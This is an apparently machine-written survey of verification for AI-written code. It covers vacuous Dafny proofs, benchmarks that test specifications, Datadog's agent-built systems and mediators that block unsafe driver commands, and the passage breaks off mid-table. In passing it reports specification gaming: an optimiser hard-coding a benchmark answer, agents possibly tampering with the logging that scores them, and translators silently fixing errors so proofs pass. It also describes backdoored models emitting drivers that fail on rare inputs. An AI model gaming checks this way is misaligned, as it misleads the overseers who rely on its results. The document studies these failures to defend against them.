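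## An audit of verified code whose proofs said little

Even a faultless kernel checks only the statement it receives, so an agent can produce "verified code" by proving almost nothing about it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes a program and its specification in Dafny. Their audit, from November 2026, asks three questions about each program:

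1. Did the verifier accept it?
2. Does the condition that the verifier proved refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?

### Returning 0 as the largest number

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
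}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int) {
  r := 0;
}
```

The specification, `MaxCorrect`, correctly requires that the result be in the list and that no element be larger. But a Dafny method states its postcondition in an `ensures` clause, and this method has none, so Dafny never checks it against `MaxCorrect`. Dafny proves only routine properties, such as that the method finishes, and accepts a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

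Adding the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` makes Dafny reject the program. Weakening `MaxCorrect` to `r >= 0` would get it accepted again. The proof would then refer to the specification, but the program would still return 0.

| `MaxCorrect` requires | Postcondition of the method | Does Dafny accept `r := 0`? | Does the postcondition refer to the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest element | None | Yes | No |
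| Any number from 0 upwards | `MaxCorrect` | Yes | Yes |
| The largest element | `MaxCorrect` | No | Yes |

To find out whether a postcondition refers to the specification, Vempaty and colleagues scan the program's syntax, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the method's postconditions and S the set of predicates and functions defined in the specification file. The program passes if

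n ≥ 1 and at least one Eᵢ mentions a name in S.

They stress that a program can fail this check and still have a meaningful proof. The clause `ensures r == 2 * x` is exactly what a doubling function needs, but it fails because it uses no name from the specification file. A predicate defined as `true` passes, although it constrains nothing. Forge's audit addresses part of this problem by rejecting contracts that amount to "true".

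### What the audit found

Vempaty and colleagues got the idea from their own code generator, VCG. Before its launch, they found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed the reference check. They built the check into VCG's repair loop, then applied it to a pipeline that Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula had published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty's team rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and in two harder sets.

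| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The rebuilt pipeline was not designed to produce such postconditions. Its prompt gives the model an example method with no postcondition, followed by `expect` statements. For the list function, these might include `expect Max([5, 3, 7]) == 7`. Dafny assumes during verification that each expectation holds and checks it only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the pipeline. They also note that the study does not separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own tendencies.

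The test results show that a user could conclude little from Dafny's acceptance of a program. On HumanEval, 1,519 of the 1,625 accepted programs passed the basic tests, but the exercises were easy. On LiveCodeBench, 38% of the accepted programs that reached the tests failed them.

VCG releases a component as verified only if it passes the reference check, so its failures are better evidence of whether the specifications capture the requirements. The team tested it on two sets of Rust problems. On MBPP-Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of those programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On part of the VeriContest benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed hidden tests.

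Some of these failures may have other causes, such as an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests. But the tests miss many weak specifications, because code can be correct even when its specification is weak. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed both the proof check and the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification.

A weak specification does no harm while the code is correct. But in a verification loop, an agent may later rewrite the code, and the verifier would then accept a version that returns 0.

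### Testing the specification

VeriContest's check compiles a postcondition into a function and runs it on right and wrong outputs. For the list [5, 3, 7], the weak `MaxCorrect` is true for the correct result, 7, but also for 0, so testing it with 0 reveals the flaw. The check applies sandbox testing to the specification, which the prover takes as given.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used such tests to measure how well AI agents write specifications for Verus, the verifier for Rust. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and asked agents to turn each English description into a precondition and a postcondition. They illustrate the possible mistakes with a simpler task, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is absent:

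| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | It excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] because a number repeats | The proof does not cover some valid inputs, so wrong code can pass |
| Precondition too loose | It admits the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | Correct code can fail, because the prover lacks an assumption |
| Postcondition too loose | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 | Wrong code can pass |
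| Postcondition too strict | It rejects −1 when the number is absent | Correct code can fail |

A tester needs valid and invalid inputs, and right and wrong outputs, to catch all four. The Codeforces problems came with an average of about 234 such cases each. Many were "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer can't normally run, so the team extended a Verus feature that compiles them into Rust functions.

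Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-source models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The failures often did not come from misunderstanding the problem. The team found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

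Without the tests that used invalid inputs or wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8%. Asking a model to review specifications is a poor substitute for running them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that had failed a test.

These test results can also be fed back to whoever wrote the specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote Dafny contracts for 110 programs. Four contracts still had faults in edge cases, with three preconditions too loose and one postcondition too strict. The researchers added statements that Dafny should reject. When Dafny accepted one, they reported the error to Claude, which then corrected all four contracts.

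Passing such tests is still weak evidence that a specification is right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, studied 7,081 AI-written contracts that Verus had accepted together with their code. Each task already had a reference contract. Tests rejected 23.6% of the AI-written contracts. The team then tried to prove that the contracts which had passed every available test were equivalent to their references, and succeeded for only 63.2%. (A failed attempt does not show that two contracts differ, so the true share may be higher.)

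They also made 943 altered contracts, each with a known change. The tests caught 771 of these, but none of the 72 with a stricter postcondition. This is partly because the test suites take their correct outputs from a single reference program. Suppose a function may return any of the shortest lists in a collection, and the reference program always returns the first one it finds. A contract that permits only that list passes every test but would reject other correct programs.

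Hidden tests also help, because an agent could fit its specification to the tests it can see. Agarwal and colleagues gave the agents only three test cases per problem.

### Errors that disappear in translation

A loop that stops only when a verifier accepts can push a specification away from the requirement. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) show this with mathematical claims. One true claim is that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. They changed 45 to 51 and gave the false claim to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina declared `x` to be a natural number, though it had made `x` a real number when translating the correct claim. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

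Program contracts have the same weakness. If no input can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the contract. A verifier can detect this by proving that the precondition is always false. Wang and colleagues found such preconditions in only about one in a thousand accepted contracts, so they explain very few of the faulty contracts in the study.

To measure how often translation hides an error, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 valid steps from mathematical solutions and made a false copy of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and a prover then tried to prove or refute the results. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translation had silently corrected the error. (A panel of language models judged 97.8% of the altered steps to be invalid, and human checks largely agreed.)

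All four models trained specifically for this kind of translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which was best at translating valid steps, did so most often on the three hardest of the four problem sets. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did so much less. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce Lean statements that a prover can prove.

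Their benchmark can't establish that a translation is faithful, because a system that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding the content.

Feedback from a compiler can cause silent corrections too. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes, stopped the Lean statement from compiling. The system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the mistake it was supposed to find, although the model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

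Existing code can mislead someone writing a specification in a similar way. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications from a requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some of the generated specifications matched the program's faulty behaviour, and others were too weak to expose the fault.

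The team also tried a workflow in which the model derives the expected conditions from the requirement alone, before it sees the code. This loop can end with a failed verification if a second model judges that the specification is right. More elaborate prompting of this kind did not fully solve the problem. But a loop must be able to end with a finding that the specification is right and the code is wrong, or it will keep rewarding specifications that fit the code.

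### Comparing a model with real executions

Input-output tests do not suit a model of a whole distributed system, where the order of events matters. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with what the real system does. It covers eleven systems, from a 213-line lock to the election procedure of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. An AI system reads the source code and writes a model in TLA+. The benchmark then checks whether the model is valid TLA+, runs, conforms to the real system, and satisfies a set of invariants and liveness properties.

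SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* describes the conformance check in its current form:

1. Engineers add logging to the real system and run it.
2. A program cuts the log into single steps, each with the state before, the action, and the state after.
3. A model checker determines, for each step, whether the same action in the model can lead from the first state to the second.
4. The benchmark reports a pass rate for each action.

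This is close to runtime monitoring, again applied to a premise of the proof. Because the program is the standard here, a mismatch points to a fault in the model, not in the program as it would with PObserve.

In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the only models of Etcd, a distributed database, that reached the conformance check. The better one matched about 15% of the logged types of action. When the team reran the benchmark in 2026 with eleven newer language models, they averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for the required properties, although most scored near 100% for syntax. Specula, an agent the team built for writing TLA+ models, now gets full scores for both conformance and properties, so the averages for language models used on their own understate the best that AI can do.

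Many of the failures occurred because the AI reproduced a textbook protocol instead of describing the actual system. When the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd, it returned essentially the model in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. In ZooKeeper, a new vote from a server replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's model kept both. The model also blocked any message from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real ZooKeeper server moves to the later round and then processes the message.

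Blocking those messages breaks the refinement condition described for P, B(I) ⊆ B(M), because it removes from the model something that real servers do in every election. Extra behaviour in a model is less dangerous, since it mostly leads to counterexamples that can't happen in practice. Konnov (2026) proposes testing that the model can perform any action the code performs, and vice versa.

A log covers only what happened while engineers were recording. In one SysMoBench run, no step used a particular lock operation, so the check could not assess that part of the model. The blog emptysqua.re points out that comparing logs with a model and then checking the model still leaves an unknown amount of the code's behaviour unexamined. It also warns that an agent that sees its own score might tamper with the logging to make the comparison pass. Monitoring in production could extend the comparison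 to paths the tests never reached.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recommend differential testing of the formal model against the program if the model can run, as Cedar's engineers do. They also prefer a mechanical translator to a language model for translating code into the formal model, because correcting one of the translator's rules fixes the same error in every later translation. Forge has such a translator.

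### What people still have to decide

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove anything useful about it, a person has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations are indivisible, and whether a request for memory can fail.

Reviewing these decisions takes skill. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) examines an AI-written specification for importing security data. The specification defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed. One of its properties states that signed data may always be imported. This property can't fail because it repeats half of the definition. The file did not even compile, so whoever published it had probably never run it. The article's author, who teaches people to write specifications, finds such empty properties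 in almost every AI-written specification, and worries that people may already need to know formal methods to get useful properties from a model. The author made this assessment in March 2026 and expected it to become outdated quickly.

Reference specifications need review too. In the VerusEval study, Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference contracts for closer inspection and found probable defects in 36. Eleven AI-written contracts had failed the comparison with a reference that lacked a guarantee. After the team added the guarantee, 10 of the 11 proved equivalent.

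## Datadog: from layered checks to deployment without human approval

When new code replaces a program that already works, the old program can serve as much of the specification. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has had AI agents write such replacements in three projects: redis-rust, Helix and Unicron. People approved the important decisions in the first two, but in Unicron, new code replaces the old code inside a running service without anyone's approval.

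Most of the evidence comes from Datadog's engineers, who describe the projects on the company's blog. They argue that AI-written software needs production data to keep it correct, and Datadog sells tools that collect such data. The redis-rust code is public, though, and its documentation is more cautiously worded than the blog.

### redis-rust: a check for each gap

Redis is a widely used database that keeps its data in memory. Keles, Menon and colleagues, in *Closing the verification loop*, describe how one agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.5, wrote a compatible server in Rust within a few hours. The server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were wrong. For example, its error messages differed from those of Redis, which can break a program that reads them. The engineers then added one check after another:

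| Check | What it does | Why the engineers added it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | A simple table runs beside the server, and both must give the same answer after every command | The server passed its tests with many details wrong |
| Deterministic simulation | Runs the code in a simulated environment and injects faults | The reference copy could not reach errors that depend on timing |
| TLA+ specifications | State what must hold while servers exchange updates | The simulation needed invariants to check |
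| Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust | Proves the rules for merging two copies of the data, up to a size limit | The merge rules needed a mathematical guarantee |
| Maelstrom, a test framework for distributed systems | Checks whether the answers of a whole cluster fit together | The engineers wanted evidence about the system as a whole |
| Copied production traffic | Redis and redis-rust receive the same real workload | The engineers wanted evidence from real use |

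Keles and colleagues write that each layer was a response to something the layer below had missed. They name actual bugs only for the step that led to the reference copy. They explain the later steps by what the earlier checks could not do, and do not say how many faults each layer caught.

The merge rules show why one of the layers had to be a proof. Each redis-rust server keeps its own copy of the data, accepts changes, and exchanges updates with the others later. All copies end up the same only if the order of the updates makes no difference. If merge(a, b) combines two versions of a value, this requires:

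merge(a, b) = merge(b, a)

merge(a, merge(b, c)) = merge(merge(a, b), c)

merge(a, a) = a

Suppose every version carries a logical time and `merge` keeps the later one. Two servers write "red" and "blue", both at time 7. If `merge` keeps its first argument when the times are equal, one server keeps "red" and the other keeps "blue", and further merges won't make them agree. Random tests might not produce that tie, but Kani will cover it because it checks every value within its limit.

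The copied traffic also exposed excessive memory use, which the earlier checks could not have caught because no specification covered it. Datadog's internal caching system runs on Redis, and the engineers gave a redis-rust cluster the same workload as a cluster of Redis 8.4. Response times were similar, but redis-rust used eight times as much memory, partly because at startup it reserved a large set of buffers that suited a benchmark. The agent read the measurements and within minutes made three changes that cut memory use by 87%, to roughly the same level as Redis.

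The public documentation states the limits more plainly. The project page, *redis-rust*, states that "this is not production software" and warns against using it in place of Redis. The project's guide for agents and engineers, *Verification Harness*, lists what the tests do not cover, including real network failures and whether stored data survives.

The guide also shows that some checks are weaker than their names suggest. With five servers, the Maelstrom test passes whether or not the answers are consistent, because the servers are designed to lag behind one another for a while and a read can legitimately miss a recent write. Only a crash or a protocol error fails the build. The test therefore can't tell a permitted delay from a write that the cluster has lost, so other tests have to check for lost writes.

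The production server and the simulation use separate code to handle transactions, which are groups of commands that take effect together. A fault in the production code could therefore go undetected however many simulations are run. The official Redis tests do run the production server, but each test file stops at the first command that redis-rust lacks. Of the 56 transaction tests, 20 passed before a missing command stopped the run.

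### Helix and deterministic simulation

Kafka carries streams of messages between programs and stores them so that each program can read at its own pace. Several agents, mainly Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote a replacement for it called Helix. This time the engineers stated the core invariants before the agents wrote any code. They also decided what the central terms meant, such as whether an "acknowledged" message is already safe on disk, instead of leaving that to the agents.

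The main check on Helix was deterministic simulation testing, in which a simulator controls everything that could make two runs of the same test differ, including network delays, the order in which threads run, the clock and the disks. The simulator derives every random choice from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same run. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), from the maker of a database for financial applications, describes the basic procedure as generating random inputs, subjecting the system to faults, and checking the safety and liveness invariants.

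One of the faults it caught in Helix was in the write-ahead log, a file in which a server records each change so that it can recover after a crash. Suppose 100 messages are waiting in memory:

1. The log removes the messages from memory.
2. It asks the disk to store them permanently.
3. The simulator makes the disk report an error.
4. The log should try again, but it no longer has the messages.

The wrong order does no harm on a healthy disk, so the code passes ordinary tests. Keles and colleagues think a reviewer could easily miss it. The simulation gave the agent a seed that reproduced the loss every time. The fix was copy-on-write, which keeps the original until the new copy is safe.

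TigerBeetle points out that some test tools examine a system only through the interface its users see. Such a tool might not detect the lost messages until someone tried to read them, whereas an internal invariant that every acknowledged message is either in memory or on disk would fail as soon as the disk reported its error.

The engineers aimed for 500 seeds per component. Once every component passed, they increased the number to 10 million across all components and then tested the whole system. Among other invariants, the system had to let readers retrieve every acknowledged message and lose no writes when the servers changed leader. A fault that appears in one run in a thousand has a 61% chance of going undetected in 500 runs, but almost no chance of going undetected in even a small share of 10 million. The engineers also used a technique called BUGGIFY, which lengthens the periods in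 which two operations can interfere, so that rare collisions become common.

Running more seeds does not help find a fault that the simulator cannot produce. The blog post *deterministic simulation testing* makes this point about real hardware, which behaves in ways the simulated network or disk can't. Simulation exposed Helix's log fault because somebody had written a simulated disk that could fail, and 10 million seeds would have passed if that disk had always worked.

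The other checks on Helix took longer and ran less often. A simulated run took about five seconds. The model checker Stateright took up to a minute, as did Kani. The engineers started with the fastest check that could prove a change wrong and moved to a stronger one when they needed more certainty. As AWS does with P, they reused the same invariants across the checks and to monitor the test deployment.

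With these checks in place, the agents could try optimisations freely and revert any that failed. In redis-rust, for example, an agent's optimisation saved processor time but broke the consistency test on a single server. In Helix, repeated attempts brought throughput to about 93% of what the disk could deliver.

People still had a small but important role. They chose the idea and the invariants, strengthened the simulation, set measurable targets and approved changes to the architecture. Keles and colleagues estimate that stating the invariants took two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. Reviewers then looked more at which invariants had passed and which seeds had run than at the code.

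Keles and colleagues conclude that the checks were strong enough to replace code review as the main source of correctness. Helix performed well in staging, a rehearsal copy of the real system, where it handled about 10,000 messages a second and took 22.2 milliseconds to send one, compared with 116 for Kafka. But they do not report how many faults passed the checks and appeared in staging, so readers cannot estimate how often the checks accepted faulty code. Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code* (2026), a customer story from July, adds that the first working version took a few days, but preparing it for production took several people and far longer. Datadog was still rolling it out when the story was published.

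### Unicron: replacing code in a running service

Datadog's customers send it measurements, such as each server's processor load, with tags like `service:checkout`. Unicron combines the measurements as they arrive, so a dashboard can read one finished total instead of scanning millions of data points. Because Unicron repeats the same calculation for every message and query, even a small saving adds up.

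Chen and Nalla, in *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, describe how a second server keeps looking for faster versions of that calculation. It uses BitsEvolve, a Datadog tool from 2025 in which language models write many variants of a function and the best ones become the starting points for the next generation. Each new version goes through five stages:

1. Specialization: a tool writes one customer's identity and queries into the function as constants, so that the compiler can delete everything this customer doesn't need.
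2. Evolution: a language model writes faster variants over several generations.
3. Proof: Verus proves safety properties of the libraries that decode incoming messages.
4. Comparison: Unicron runs the new version on real messages that it held back from the evolution stage. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the output and rejects the version if this differs from the old code's.
5. Live replacement: Unicron loads the new version as a WebAssembly module. Batches in progress finish on the old code and new batches use the new code, so the service never stops.

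In the run that Chen and Nalla report in detail, a customer was tracking 100 services with one query for each. After three generations with Claude Opus 4.6, throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, or 3.7 times the old rate. Specialization alone raised throughput by 44.5%, and the model's changes raised it by a further 155% (1.445 × 2.55 ≈ 3.7). A second workload reached 6.4 times the old rate.

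The engineers had deliberately scaled the service down to measure it under load. They also compared the new code with a general function that has to work for every customer, so part of the gain comes from giving up that generality. Still, the model found something that a compiler would not. In simplified form, the old code compares every data point with all 100 queries:

```
for point in message:
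    for query in queries:
        if query.service in point.services:
            total[query] += point.value
```

The new code builds a table when it starts, then looks up each point once. A simple version of that idea could read:

```
for point in message:
    query = query_for[point.services[0]]
    total[query] += point.value
```

### What the word "verified" covers

Unicron uses all three kinds of check, and Chen and Nalla write that "every property we care about is machine-checkable". The simplified code above contains an invented fault that we can use to test that claim. Suppose one machine runs two services and has the tags `service:checkout` and `service:payments`. The old code adds the machine's load to both services' totals. The new code reads only the first tag, so it leaves the load out of the second total.

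| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Verus proofs | They succeed, because the libraries decode the message correctly |
| Held-back messages | They expose the fault only if one of them contains a machine with two service tags |
| WebAssembly sandbox | It allows the code to run, because the code stays within its own memory |
| Digital signature on the module | It is valid, because the module did come from the evolution server |

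The proofs are useful on their own. One format they cover is the varint, in which each byte holds seven bits of a number and one bit that indicates whether another byte follows. A 64-bit number needs at most ten bytes, but a corrupt message could indicate that more follow. A decoder that doesn't enforce the limit would then overflow or read past the end of the message. Verus rules out both errors for every possible message.

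But the proofs concern the libraries, which stay the same across versions of the aggregation function, so this stage can't separate good candidates from bad ones unless a candidate also edits a library. Verus checks that a caller meets a library's preconditions only when the caller is also being verified, and Chen and Nalla describe no proof about the evolved function. They introduce the project as a step towards "proof carrying code", meaning programs that come with a proof about their own behaviour, but the code they describe the language model writing comes with only a hash match and a signature.

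The evidence that the new code matches the old therefore comes from the held-back messages, whose number Chen and Nalla do not give. A server that receives 7,106 messages a second takes in about two million in five minutes. Even if it held back all of them, they were independent samples of its traffic, and every output matched, the new code could still get up to 1.5 messages in a million wrong, at 95% confidence. At the new speed, that would be one error every 25 seconds. AWS, by comparison, checked its new authorization engine against 10¹⁵ samples.

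In *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code*, Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues measured the inputs that one of Datadog's text-processing functions received in production. Fewer than 3% contained non-ASCII characters, and less than 0.01% of those non-ASCII inputs were invalid. That is fewer than three invalid inputs in a million, so a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none.

Traffic can also change after the comparison. For example, a customer might put two services on one machine for the first time when the new code is already in use. The WebAssembly sandbox stays in force after the replacement, but Chen and Nalla describe no further check of the output and no rule for going back to the old code. The server checks every five minutes whether a better version is ready, but this doesn't test the version it is running.

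Such a monitor could run the old function on one message in a thousand. The old function takes 3.7 times as long, so this would add about 0.4% to the server's work. The monitor would detect rare faults slowly, though. If one message in a million came out wrong, the first mismatch would take about 11 hours to appear on average, after roughly 1,000 wrong results. This may be acceptable if the server can correct its totals afterwards.

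### Why Unicron holds messages back

An optimiser that has access to its test will fit its code to the test. Miretskiy and colleagues ran into this when they used BitsEvolve to speed up a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The benchmark tested only the 42nd number. BitsEvolve got a perfect score by writing that answer, 267,914,296, into the code and leaving every other case as slow as before.

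The same trick would be worse in Unicron, where a candidate that knew the test messages could return the expected output and skip the calculation. Chen and Nalla therefore split the incoming messages into two sets, and the evolution stage never receives the set used for the comparison. An audit cited in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) supports this precaution. It examined small programs for graphics processors that an optimisation system had accepted, and found correctness failures in 39.5% of them.

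Holding messages back does not make the sample more varied, because both sets come from the same traffic. Repeated attempts also weaken the test, and this evolutionary search is designed to keep making them indefinitely. If each faulty candidate has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass.

Even so, an aggregation function is close to ideal for this method. The old code gives the right answer for any message, so nobody has to write a specification. The function only returns numbers, so Unicron can run two versions on the same message and discard one result. Running two versions of code that sends payments would pay people twice, unless a stand-in received the second payment. Real traffic supplies as many test inputs as needed. The function is also small, which helps because Chen and Nalla found that the model's code often broke off in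 the middle when a file was longer than about 16 kilobytes.

Because the old code is the standard, a candidate that corrected an old mistake would fail the comparison. Requiring an exact match can also be too strict. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so a faster version that added the same values in another order could be rejected over the last digit. Such rejections waste some good candidates, but wrongly rejecting a candidate is safer than wrongly accepting one.

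### A proof that old and new code agree

Ye and colleagues replace the sample with a proof. Their agents take a function f, write a faster version f′, and prove in Lean that

for every x, f(x) = f′(x).

As in Unicron, the old code is the specification, but a wrong version can't pass by luck, however many versions the agent tries. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found faster versions with complete proofs for 156 of 189 small functions. The median function became only 12% faster, but some gains were much larger. One function searched for the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination, and the agent's version ran more than 4,000 times as fast by storing intermediate results in a table.

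They also tested 17 applications, which other agents had first translated into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. The optimised versions were faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, again by about 12% on average. Comparing these gains with Unicron's much larger ones is unfair to the proof-based method, because Ye and colleagues required the new code to agree with the old on every input and did not let the agents tailor it to a known workload.

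Their paper does describe how a proof could allow such tailoring, although they did not try it in these experiments. The agent states a condition P that it expects the inputs to meet, and proves that its fast version g agrees with f whenever P holds. The program then checks P on each input:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise.

So h agrees with f on every input. This would suit Unicron well, since P could be the condition that every machine in the message has exactly one service tag, which belongs to one of the 100 queries. A message from a machine with two services would go to the old code, which is slower but adds the machine's load to both totals. The check would take a little time on every message, but it would keep working after the traffic changed.

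However, the proofs need code in a language that supports them. The applications translated into Lean ran at about 15% of their original speed on average, even after optimisation. Datadog already uses Verus, which works on Rust directly, so it might avoid that slowdown. Each new version would still need a proof of the equality, produced in minutes and without help, and neither team has shown that this can be done for a service like Unicron.

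### When the checks themselves are wrong

Keles and colleagues raise the objection that automatic checks create confidence in wrong behaviour if the invariants are incomplete. They answer that measurements and logs from production show where the real system departs from the expected one. Engineers or agents then add the missing rule, and every later version has to satisfy it.

This worked for redis-rust's memory use. The fault showed up in a measurement that somebody was already collecting, it harmed no one, and the agent could fix it in minutes. The fault involving the machine with two service tags would be harder to catch, because Unicron would report high throughput and no errors while one of its totals was too low. Only comparing that total with the correct one would reveal the fault.

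In *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing*, Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024) explain how a global outage on 8 March 2023 shaped Courier, a message queue that Datadog's engineers wrote by hand. A sudden loss of machines had severely reduced the capacity of the company's systems, partly because some databases stop entirely when they lose a majority of their machines. A single cluster of 100 machines stops after losing 51, but if those machines were split into ten clusters of ten, up to eight clusters could survive the same loss.

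The engineers turned this into a requirement that throughput fall gradually as machines fail. They split Courier's data across several small clusters, simulated the design, and then disabled machines in a staging environment to see whether the real program behaved as predicted. The outage led to better checks, as Keles and colleagues describe, but customers had already lost the service by then.

Engineers found another gap in Courier's checks before it did any damage. A model checker had explored 5,515,710 states of a TLA+ model without finding a lost message, but the model left out how the underlying database handles conflicting transactions. The engineers discovered a class of bugs there when they compared the code with the model. This kind of review takes time, but unlike production data, it can reveal a gap before a failure occurs.

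An action whose effects can't be undone has to be checked before it happens. With an infusion pump, for example, the first failure can harm a patient. Suppose new code miscalculates one dose in 100,000, and its makers compare it with the old code on 10,000 recorded doses. The new code has a 90% chance of passing. If 1,000 pumps then each give 20 doses a day, the first wrong dose will come after about five days. The makers can add that case to their tests, which will protect later patients but not the one who received the wrong dose.

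Keles and colleagues partly accept this. They advise devoting resources to checks in proportion to the harm a failure would cause, and keeping a person involved wherever a machine can't verify a property. Datadog's later project Temper follows that advice more closely than Unicron does. Its agents write specifications instead of ordinary code, and Temper runs an application directly from its specification once the specification passes four automatic checks. According to the project's page, *Temper*, the system records every action, looks for patterns such as repeated failures, and proposes changes to the specification. A person then approves or rejects each change.

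That approval is worth keeping because a safety rule that often blocks an action produces a record of repeated failures, and removing the rule would make the record look better. If nurses kept requesting doses above a pump's limit, for example, no one could tell from the data alone whether the limit was too low or was protecting patients.

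## Checking each action at run time: generated device drivers and proved monitors

When an action can't be undone, such as overwriting the only copy of a file, a monitor has to be able to block it beforehand. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes such a monitor for device drivers, the programs that turn an operating system's requests into commands for hardware such as a disk or network card.

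### A driver that can only propose

Hu and colleagues expect companies to have AI models write a separate driver for each machine, tuned to its hardware and workload, and regenerate it whenever needs change. A proof covers one version of the code, so every new driver would need a new proof. They also assume that an attacker may have tampered with the model, for example through its training data. A driver from such a model could behave correctly until it receives a rare input.

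Their answer is to take away the driver's power to act. The driver runs in isolation, with no direct access to the device. Only a mediator, a fixed program that people write by hand, can send the device commands. A write to disk then takes six steps:

1. The operating system's kernel asks the mediator to write eight blocks, starting at block 100, from memory buffer B.
2. The mediator passes the request to the driver.
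3. The driver asks which places in the device's command queue are free. The mediator answers and attaches a token, a value that the driver can't forge and that ties the answer to this request.
4. The driver proposes a complete command and hands back the token.
5. The mediator compares the command with the request, of which it has kept its own copy. The operation, block number, length and buffer must all match. The driver may choose only the place in the queue, and only a free one.
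6. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and reads the result from the device. If not, it refuses, and nothing reaches the disk.

Each token works once, so a request can't lead to two writes.

Suppose the driver proposes block 200 instead of 100. The command would overwrite whatever is in block 200 with data meant for block 100. A test would catch this only if it used a block number that triggers the fault. An IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can access, would allow the read because the device is reading from buffer B, as it should, and the IOMMU never receives the block number. A monitor that checks the command against the device's rules but not the kernel's request would also accept it, since 200 is a legal block. The mediator compares the driver's block number with the kernel's and rejects the command because they differ.

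The comparison works because the driver does not influence the number 100. Forge's contracts were not independent in this way, because they came from the code they were meant to check.

A new driver needs no new proof, because the mediator and its specification stay the same. Hu and colleagues still think verifying drivers is useful, because a correct driver makes fewer proposals that the mediator must reject, which keeps the device available more of the time.

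Hu and colleagues state that their design has no implementation, formal semantics, machine-checked proof or measurements. The mediator could slow drivers down because it handles commands one at a time, which would undercut the reason for generating a driver for each machine, namely speed. They concede that it is fair to doubt whether drivers would still be fast enough with the check. The mediator would also need trusted code to turn an approved command into the signals the hardware expects, and a mistake in that code could still send the data to block 200.

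### Which actions a mediator can check

Hu and colleagues give six conditions that a set of actions must meet before a mediator can check them. They contrast the driver's commands with the writes that a file system sends to a disk:

| Condition | What the mediator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
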